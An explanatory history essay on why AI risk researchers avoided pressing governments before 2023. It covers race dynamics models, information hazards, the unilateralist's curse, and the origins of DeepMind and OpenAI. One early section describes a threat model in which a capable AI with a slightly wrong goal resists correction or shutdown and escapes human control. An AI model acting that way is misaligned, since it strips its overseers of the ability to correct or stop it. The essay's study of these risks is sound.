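# Why AI risk researchers held back from engaging governments before 2023

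## Who the AI risk community was and what engaging governments could mean

From about 2000, a small number of researchers, donors and campaigners worked on the possibility that future artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or death on a mass scale. Before 2023, most people in this AI risk community did not press governments to act on it. Some had considered doing so but decided against it because they feared that early advocacy would start a race between states, provoke a backlash or fix a bad policy in place. Restraint here means choosing not to press governments when one could have tried. Not everyone accepted it, and one of the main organisations campaigned and lobbied for years.

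### The organisations

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, the original goal was to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, now called alignment, and the institute turned to it. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were key funders of the field in those years, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2013 the institute took its current name, cut back its public outreach and concentrated on mathematics. It was still small in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, later the community's main funder, reviewed its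 work and estimated its budget at about $2 million a year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from the technology writer James Martin. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its long-serving researchers, FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which began as a chapter of a book on threats to humanity in general, brought FHI fame and then funding. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Much of the second grant went unspent because the philosophy faculty froze hiring. The political scientist Allan Dafoe established FHI's Governance of AI Program in 2017. It became the institute's largest team and left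 the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. They announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, as *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* explained about nine months later. The first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015. CSER's *About us* page gives a full-time team of fourteen, who split their attention between AI, biological and environmental risks. The centre has run on donations, including Tallinn's, and academic grants.

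Tallinn was also one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, along with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran it at first, and it now has more than 20 full-time staff. FLI's *Finances* page credits Elon Musk with the seed money for its first research grants programme. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI Shiba Inu coins that were eventually worth $665.8 million, according to *AI apocalypse* (2024), a reprinted Politico article. FLI is the organisation that campaigned and lobbied. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists advocacy at the United Nations, in the United States government and in the institutions of the European Union among its ordinary work.

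Open Philanthropy made grants and mostly did not speak to the public. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It took up AI risk in 2015. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported having given more than $4 billion since 2014, most of it to other causes such as global health (Coefficient Giving 2025). By July 2022 it had given MIRI over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. It also gave FLI $1.9 million.

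These five groups overlapped in people and funding. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of CSER, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants. Many of the people involved belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The community was so small that if a funder and a few respected researchers shared a view about governments, many others could end up acting on it without being told to.

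### The danger they had in mind

The worry was mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do, and systems more capable still, rather than the AI of the day. Bostrom and his FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong argued that a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone doesn't ensure good conduct. Bostrom added that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful, since a system can usually achieve more with more resources and can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and people might not be able to overrule it. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an account of Open Philanthropy's work by two of its leaders, add dangers that could arise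 even if AI systems did what people told them to. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature, a dictatorship could use it to make itself permanent, and military systems could change so fast that a crisis escalates before anyone can intervene. Competition makes all of these dangers worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a winner-takes-all contest between AI projects and found that it can push them to hurry and take less care. People in the field call this pressure race dynamics. It mattered for politics as well as engineering, because warning governments about the power of AI might also persuade them to join the race.

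The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the entire human species. FHI's researchers also counted a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that includes mass death that humanity would survive. Open Philanthropy preferred to talk about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, a set of narrow systems could meet it without any of them being an AGI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

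Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. It motivated much of the funding, because on that view extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people and leaves the rest to recover. AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape how people build and use AI. A person could therefore work full time on AI governance, advising companies or studying the history of arms control, without asking a government for anything.

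When governments discussed AI before 2023, they focused on other issues. The first was competitiveness. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the American executive order of 2019 had "Maintaining American Leadership" in its title. Governments also worried about automation and jobs, and drew up ethical principles on privacy, discrimination and transparency. Their diplomats met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose targets without a human decision. The AI risk community had some part in these discussions. The much-quoted estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose work Sandberg traces to an Oxford programme that he counts among FHI's projects. Sandberg calls the figure widely misunderstood. But the estimate was about employment, which ministries already knew how to debate.

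### Six ways of engaging a government

People who rejected one way of engaging governments often practised another, so the forms need separating.

Public campaigning means using open letters, films, press work and protest to get voters and journalists to demand action. FLI did this with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about autonomous weapons. Lobbying for a specific law is narrower and means asking legislators to pass, amend or reject a particular text. FLI's lobbyists did this with the European Union's AI Act, and *AI apocalypse* reports that they helped get rules on general-purpose "foundational" models into it.

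In a consultation, the government chooses the subject and the questions, and outsiders reply, as CSER did when the European Commission published its draft of the same act. In a private briefing, an expert explains a problem to officials or legislators, usually at their request, and need not recommend anything. FHI did a lot of briefing, some of it in open session. Sandberg names eight of its people whom the British Parliament invited to present, including Bostrom, Dafoe and the philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom also spoke at the United Nations in October 2015. At least two of the eight, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, specialised in biological risks, so the invitations were not necessarily all about AI.

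The remaining forms of engagement are less direct. A donor can fund policy research. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. An organisation can also help people get government posts, where they may advise or make decisions. Several of FHI's junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy.

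People in the AI risk community were most reluctant to campaign or lobby for particular laws. They were much less reluctant to do policy research or place people in office, which many of them regarded as the responsible alternative. Consultations and briefings fell in between, as people tended to respond when officials asked but seldom volunteered. This pattern follows from the community's fears, since a campaign or bill publicly commits its backers to a demand that they cannot easily withdraw if it turns out to be mistaken. Research and training let people wait until they know more before choosing what to demand. The usual name for this was capacity-building, which covers training people, founding institutes and gaining credibility now in order to influence policy later.

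The community therefore did have contact with governments, but it rarely asked people in power to act on catastrophic risk in particular. Campaigning publicly also did not necessarily mean warning about that risk. A film about autonomous weapons, for example, was a highly public form of campaigning, but it covered a subject that diplomats were already discussing, and a viewer could agree with all of it without being told that humanity might lose control of AI.

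### Would governments have stayed silent anyway?

Before 2023, governments said little about catastrophic risk from AI. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The causal question is whether governments said little in the earlier years because the people who were worried did not speak up, or would have said little anyway.

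Several rival explanations do not involve restraint: the subject sounded like science fiction, leading AI researchers dismissed it, there was no obvious measure to take, and the public did not care.

There is testimony for some of these. Sandberg remembers that many of FHI's topics "once elicited sneers of derision", and that AI practitioners doubted whether AI safety had any real science in it. FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer that doubt. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was publicly dismissive of the subject as late as 2017. Berger and Oehlsen write that there "weren't many obvious interventions to make" when Open Philanthropy entered the field. All this evidence comes from the community's own members and chroniclers, and it mostly describes the reactions of academics and engineers. It makes a cold reception in government likely, but we can't infer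 from it what a minister would have done if a delegation of respected scientists had made a specific request.

The rival explanations are also hard to separate from restraint. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had often talked about alignment in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. If that is right, some of the dismissal was a reaction to early advocates, and anyone who had watched it happen had a reason to avoid ministers until the field looked more respectable. But silence also leaves the ridicule unanswered. The lack of an obvious measure is hard to separate from restraint too, because it left willing advocates with nothing to ask for and would have left a willing government with nothing to enact.

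Restraint can explain the lack of a campaign only if the community had the means to run one, and for most of the period it had few staff and little money. FHI started with a handful of researchers who had to seek academic grants on less relevant topics to cover their costs. CSER had no postdoctoral staff until 2015, and MIRI's whole budget in 2016 would have paid for a modest lobbying office and nothing else. Substantial funding arrived later, with Open Philanthropy's larger grants from 2017 and Buterin's gift in 2021. Restraint is therefore a much more plausible explanation for the silence from about 2016 to 2022 than for the silence before it. Still, a few people could have approached the government at any time, since a letter to a minister costs nothing and Rees had a seat in the House of Lords from 2005.

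OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months FLI had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and many others had joined in. Officials could see the technology for themselves at almost the same time as they began to hear the warnings, so the change in 2023 fits either account. The more telling evidence is what officials did when someone warned them before 2023.

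## The first arguments for staying quiet, up to 2016

The earliest writing on whether to involve governments in AI risk was almost all theoretical and came mainly from people at MIRI and FHI between 2008 and 2013. They had little evidence of how officials would react to a warning, so they reasoned from game theory, auctions and the history of nuclear weapons. Few of them concluded that anyone should keep quiet, but others could later cite their ideas as reasons to do so.

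### Doubts about states, 2008 to 2013

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky sorted ways of reducing risk by how much cooperation they require. He thought strategies requiring everyone to cooperate were unworkable. A majoritarian strategy requires most members of a large group, such as a legislature or an electorate, to cooperate. He called this "sometimes workable, if you have decades in which to do your work", because its supporters must first build a movement and then make it a force in public policy. A local strategy requires only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. Yudkowsky usually preferred local strategies, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than achieving a global political change. MIRI's plan, to work out how to build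 a safe AI, was a local strategy.

Yudkowsky's objection to politics in 2008 was mostly that it would take too long and would probably fail. In 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, added that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, and gave this as a reason to concentrate on "Friendly AI", their name for aligned AI. Yudkowsky has since changed course. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, the online forum he founded, refers to his proposed framework for AI regulation.

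Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why states might race and why a treaty would be difficult. They started from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up the design of their own successors. They thought drones barely disturb the balance of power, because a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons. An intelligence explosion, however, could turn a lead of a few months into a lead of many technological generations, perhaps enough to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. Leads of a few months are realistic, since the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union was four years behind even with spies inside the American project. A state that believed this would want to go fast, and would accept more risk than was good for humanity, because an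 accident would threaten everyone while the winner kept most of the benefits.

For the same reasons, Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. But inspectors can find the rare materials and large equipment that nuclear weapons require, whereas AI research requires only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would need "incredibly intrusive" access to both, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish. They thought an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high near-term risk.

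They did not advise anyone to keep this from officials, but their argument helps explain the fear that a warning could draw a state into the race.

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, doubted that political and business leaders would cope with advanced AI without special efforts by people like himself. He considered a case for hope, whose structure he credited to Shulman. The argument was that AI would probably give visible signs of its approach, because progress in fields such as vision and speech had mostly been smooth. Leaders tend to respond to visible dangers, as they did with asteroids, and they would also have a selfish reason to act, since an AI disaster would kill them too. Muehlhauser replied that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance that AI would arrive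 without visible signs above 10%. Even if leaders did take precautions, he expected them to be insufficient.

His follow-up in June 2013, *Elites and AI*, answered "probably not" and collected other people's views, cautioning that they did not represent any particular group. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a last-minute scramble that would probably come too late. The economist James Miller thought the United States and China might both race despite knowing the danger, because each would gain by going fast whatever the other did. Anna Salamon of MIRI was more hopeful. She pointed out that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so everyone has an incentive to solve the problem together. Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, expected governments to become more concerned about safety as human-level AI visibly approached.

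MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, to look for historical parallels. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports that he compared past cases with the arrival of AGI in six respects, including unpredictable timing, little experience of the danger and a need for difficult global coordination. Climate change was a weak parallel because most of its harm falls on poor people, so leaders have less personal reason to prevent it. The 2008 financial crisis was closer, since it hurt many powerful people, who nevertheless failed to prevent it. Senior officials had ignored the warnings of Brooksley Born, an American regulator, about excessive borrowing, and some of the risks fell outside every agency's responsibilities. Sinick counted this as modest evidence against expecting policy-makers to handle AI well, but noted that they may have been surprisingly quick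 to deal with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. MIRI had looked at only a few cases and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

None of this is an argument for staying quiet. MIRI wanted to know how much effort to put into AI risk compared with other problems, and doubts about leaders were a reason to put in more. Those doubts also have mixed implications for advocacy. If leaders ignore good warnings, as they ignored Born's, a warning about AI is worth less. But if they failed in 2008 partly because nobody was responsible for the problem, someone who kept pressing an agency to take responsibility could have helped. MIRI did not pursue the question far. Its turn to mathematics that year was a move away from strategy research, according to *a conversation about MIRI strategy* held in October 2013.

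### Warnings as an information hazard

The idea that a warning could itself do damage came from another line of work. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper, which was available in draft by 2009, catalogues such hazards. Bostrom said that he was not trying to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and that anyone drawing policy conclusions would need to do that first.

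Bostrom's categories include data hazards, such as the published genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and idea hazards, which are dangerous even without such detail. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible, for example, may be enough to start a capable team working on one. The category most relevant to warning governments is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a powerful idea increases a risk, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom reasoned that a person who wants to do harm has countless options and must search among them, so defenders who talk mainly about viral attacks tell an enemy where to look. He therefore thought it a mistake to assume that further discussion of a published idea is harmless.

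Applied to AI, the argument begins with an official in 2011, who would have known of superhuman machines from films and perhaps newspapers but would not have regarded them as a matter for the defence budget. Suppose respected scientists then explain to him that the first country to build such a machine might be able to disarm all the others. They have singled out one technology from many and given him a reason to hurry, even though they have revealed no secret. This can go wrong even if the official isn't malicious, as long as he trusts his own country with the technology more than he trusts its rivals.

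There was a little evidence that officials would react this way. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, and reported the conversation in a footnote to a 2010 paper. The consensus was that the American government wouldn't try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. The discussion was informal and hypothetical, and the participants did not make policy, but most of the early arguments had no actual reactions from people in the armed forces to support them.

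Bostrom's paper also contains several points in favour of speaking. He wrote that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because people infer that a secret must be valuable. *Spycatcher*, for example, was a dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also described a "signaling hazard", in which able researchers avoid a subject that attracts cranks to protect their reputations, and society then neglects something important. This harm from silence fits the ridicule that FHI's researchers remembered. He also suggested that a country with a large military lead may be better off slowing its weapons research, because its discoveries leak to its enemies and both sides move on to more destructive weapons. An American official who understood this might conclude that there was no need to rush. Bostrom himself wrote openly in the same paper that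 AI exceeding human reasoning would pose an existential risk.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, an essayist in the effective altruism movement, asked donors to consider funding work on peace and arms control, since hostility between states would make an AI race more dangerous. A friend warned him against publicising the idea, because governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave less time for safety research. Tomasik thought people should take this concern seriously, and suggested that if it proved decisive they could promote international cooperation without explaining why. But his "gut feeling" was that talking about arms races was "not too risky".

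He gave several reasons. Super-powerful AI was already in popular films, so nobody could contain the idea. Governments can't develop inspections or restrictions for a technology they don't know about. If they hear about it decades ahead, they have time to negotiate and lose little by waiting for other governments, but they might panic if they find out late. A specific danger is also more persuasive than a general appeal for world peace. And he had never heard anyone except his friend criticise people for talking too much in public about arms races.

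The point about films is weak because, as Bostrom's account of attention hazards implies, an idea can be well known without anyone in government acting on it. The point about time is stronger, and it applies to the whole policy of restraint. If agreement is easiest while the technology is still far away, people who wait until they are sure what to ask for miss the best years for asking. Tomasik also doubted that keeping governments out would prevent a race. A race between two states might be easier to settle than one among a dozen private developers, such as the later race involving DeepMind and OpenAI.

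Readers of the essay's LessWrong version disagreed about this. One thought that governments might overlook AI until it was too late for them to build it first, and that "we should probably encourage" them to overlook it. Another worried that any warning about AI's dangers would also advertise its power, and didn't know whether a warning would make disaster more or less likely. This uncertainty about whether success would help or harm became important again years later, when the main funder explained its hesitation.

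### A model of the race

The fear that governments would race depends on racing being dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report, used a small mathematical model to show how a race could be dangerous. It was published in a journal in 2016. Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he contributed to the report.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so a less capable team can catch up by cutting precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A winner that chose s = 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

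Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage d, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can accept defeat. The leader's AI then succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so defeat is worth (1 − e)s. Alternatively, the runner-up can try to win. To make up the gap it must cut its own safety to just below s − d, and since it values its own success at 1, winning is worth about s − d. It has no reason to challenge once these are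 equal:

s − d = (1 − e)s, which gives s = d/e.

The leader can choose this level and still win. If it were more careful, the runner-up would gain by taking less care than the leader. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and d/e.

In this model, disaster is more likely when the race is close and the teams dislike each other. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, because losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it, and winning would require cutting its safety to 0.2, which would also be worth 0.2. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes full precautions and there is no disaster. The same is true at the original enmity if the lead grows to 0.5.

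Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
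| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Each team then has to choose one level of safety for all situations, and a small cut improves its chance of winning only slightly. When all capabilities are public, the teams know when the race is close, and the leader then has to cut precautions until the runner-up gives up. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little hope of winning without taking risks. Disasters are then most likely when every team is weak, since one of them still wins. This explains why public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower, as it is in the second row. Armstrong and colleagues called the result a special case of an information hazard.

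The model doesn't directly support an argument against telling governments about AI, because the information in it concerns how good the teams are at building AI. A real government that had never heard of the danger might take too few precautions out of ignorance, and a warning might make it more careful. The model can't represent that benefit, because every team in it already knows that cutting safety can cause a disaster and exactly how likely one is.

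"Racing to the Precipice" gives two indirect reasons for caution about warning governments. A warning that brings another state into the race adds a team, which raises the danger in most of the settings that Armstrong and colleagues examined. In the table, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A warning might also raise enmity by turning a commercial or scientific competition into a national one. Both reasons depend on whether a warning would have these effects, which the model can't show because it takes the number of teams and their enmity as given.

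The model also has no treaties, regulators, inspections or penalties for recklessness. The teams choose only once, so they can't punish a rival later for breaking a promise. Armstrong and colleagues presented it as a simple model and suggested some refinements. Their practical suggestions go beyond its equations: building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and agreeing not to race when the situation is particularly dangerous. Nations probably couldn't do most of this without their governments knowing what it was for. A person could therefore accept the whole paper and conclude that somebody should talk to governments soon, as long as the talks were about cooperation.

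Miller compared an AI race between states to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) later argued that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will. They argued that racing would itself endanger the states involved, through war between great powers or loss of control of the AI. If they are right, convincing officials of the danger makes cooperation easier, so the early writers' main worry about warning governments is much weaker. But cooperation still requires each government to believe that the other has been convinced too.

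### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave a reason to hesitate even to someone who had weighed all of this and decided that a warning would do more good than harm. It examined cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, had circulated as an FHI working paper since 2013.

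Their model assumes that all the actors want what is best for everyone. Each makes an estimate of the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, each actor has some probability p of wrongly thinking it good. The probability that all N actors get it right is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them takes the harmful step is:

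P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 10%, then P is 41% for five actors and 65% for ten. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. The most optimistic person decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more likely that person is to be badly wrong. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner tends to overpay because the highest bid usually comes from the person who most overestimated the item's value. In a published reply, Armstrong (2016) also started from the auction and from what the other bidders' estimates imply about the winner's estimate.

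The paper describes a historical case similar to the one facing the AI risk community. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany might be working on a bomb and told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this with triggering the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat. The paper leaves open whether speaking was a mistake, but the case shows how one scientist's judgement about a rival can lead a government to start building a weapon.

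Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. They can also discount their own optimism by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one worked example with two actors, each should act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54, on a scale where the typical error is 1. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. When neither method settles the matter, a person can keep a private opinion but defer to the group, or "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might hold a vote, or if it can't, each member can imagine how a vote would go.

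Tomasik's essay is an early example of roughly this behaviour. He told LessWrong readers that he had consulted people in two private conversations before posting, and that they generally thought sharing it on the forum would do more good than harm. He wasn't sure that making governments aware of the issue would be bad, but he wanted "careful consensus" before anyone tried. Consulting others was a small burden for him, and he did publish. The same rule would have affected someone who wanted to write to a minister much more, because he set a higher standard for approaching governments than for posting on a forum.

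The reasoning fits warnings to governments in some ways. Anyone with the right contacts could give one, and nobody can make an official forget the point once he has understood it. But the model also assumes that a step has its full effect as soon as one person takes it, which fits less well. An official may well ignore a single unknown researcher and pay attention only when many respected scientists agree. In that case, those who refuse to join can prevent the warning. Bostrom and colleagues recognised this kind of situation, which they called spoiling, and compared it to a veto in the United Nations Security Council. The same mathematics applies, but to refusing instead of acting. If a useful warning needs ten signatures, and each scientist has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one refuses.

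The formula also assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but members of the AI risk community read the same papers, depended on some of the same donors and often knew one another. If ten people all rely on the same judgement, and that judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that one of them takes a harmful step is 10%, well below the 65% in the formula. The curse is weaker in such a group because its members disagree less. Deferring to the group is also less useful, since ten people's opinions contain little more information than one person's. If they all wrongly think a good warning is dangerous, nobody gives it, and a vote would confirm the mistake.

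Bostrom and colleagues discussed the danger of collective caution, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those people, he would probably have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters more readily than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders. They also accepted that if a group is already biased against acting alone, their principle makes the bias worse. A later LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, complained that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. If that was common, the argument mostly held back people who wanted to act, and rarely led anyone to ask whether the group was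 wrong to wait.

It was also unclear who should be in the group. A vote among people able to brief a minister would have included perhaps a few dozen researchers and donors. Bostrom and colleagues thought there could be moral grounds for including everyone affected by the decision, and withholding a warning about human extinction affects the whole public. But nobody could ask the public whether to tell governments about the danger without governments hearing about it too.

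## How warnings about AI helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010 to 2015

While MIRI and FHI were theorizing about how a warning about AI might backfire, their own warnings were already reaching investors and engineers. Some funded safety research. Others decided to build advanced AI themselves, and their companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, came to lead the field. The theorists had mostly had to guess how people would react to a warning, and now they could see how some did, although these were private individuals and not officials.

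### DeepMind and its investors

In 2010, three men in Britain were looking for money to build AGI: the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Shane Legg, and Mustafa Suleyman. In an interview posted on LessWrong in 2011, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), all three had a connection to Yudkowsky and believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman saw no contradiction between recognizing the risks and building the technology. He said that nobody wanted to eliminate or pause such technologies, and that "the goal is to mitigate the downsides."

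The AI risk community also helped DeepMind's founders find their first major investor. According to *Book Review*'s retelling of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, MIRI's conference on the future of AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who already funded MIRI. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction, but they describe a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, for which Hassabis had spent a year preparing to talk about chess. The two accounts are compatible. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million. Tallinn is sometimes named as a founding investor too, but he says his fund invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

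Musk met Hassabis in about 2012 and told him that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of this danger, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical essay from 2017, writes instead that Musk had already accepted the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom and regarded Mars as a refuge from AI. If Metz and colleagues are right, Musk learned of the danger from the head of an AI company, and might have done so even if MIRI and FHI had stayed silent.

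Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in a deal that became public in January 2014. The founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it built. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Mallaby gives other reasons, according to *Book review*, a second review of his book. In his account, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, and chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power.

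Musk had tried to stop the sale. In *Complaint*, the first of his lawsuits against OpenAI, Musk (2024) described how he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. In a final hour-long call, he told Hassabis that Larry Page, who ran Google, should not control the future of AI. Musk may have helped cause the sale, since by Mallaby's account he had boasted to Page about his investment.

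### The plan to get there before Google

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, also read it. In February 2015 Altman published an essay that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second part, published a few days later, he argued that the American government and all others should regulate its development. Most of the AI risk community preferred not to ask for such regulation.

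On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote privately to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, which would obviously comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that emerged from their later court case.

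Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and would begin with seven to ten people. The technology would be used for the good of the world, and five people would decide how when it was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy.

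Altman's last point was about a "regulation letter" that he and Musk had evidently discussed before. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the text from the court file. Altman thought it best to wait until the lab was running, then release the letter with a message that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave Musk's name off it, and suspected that more people would support it once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all" that evening.

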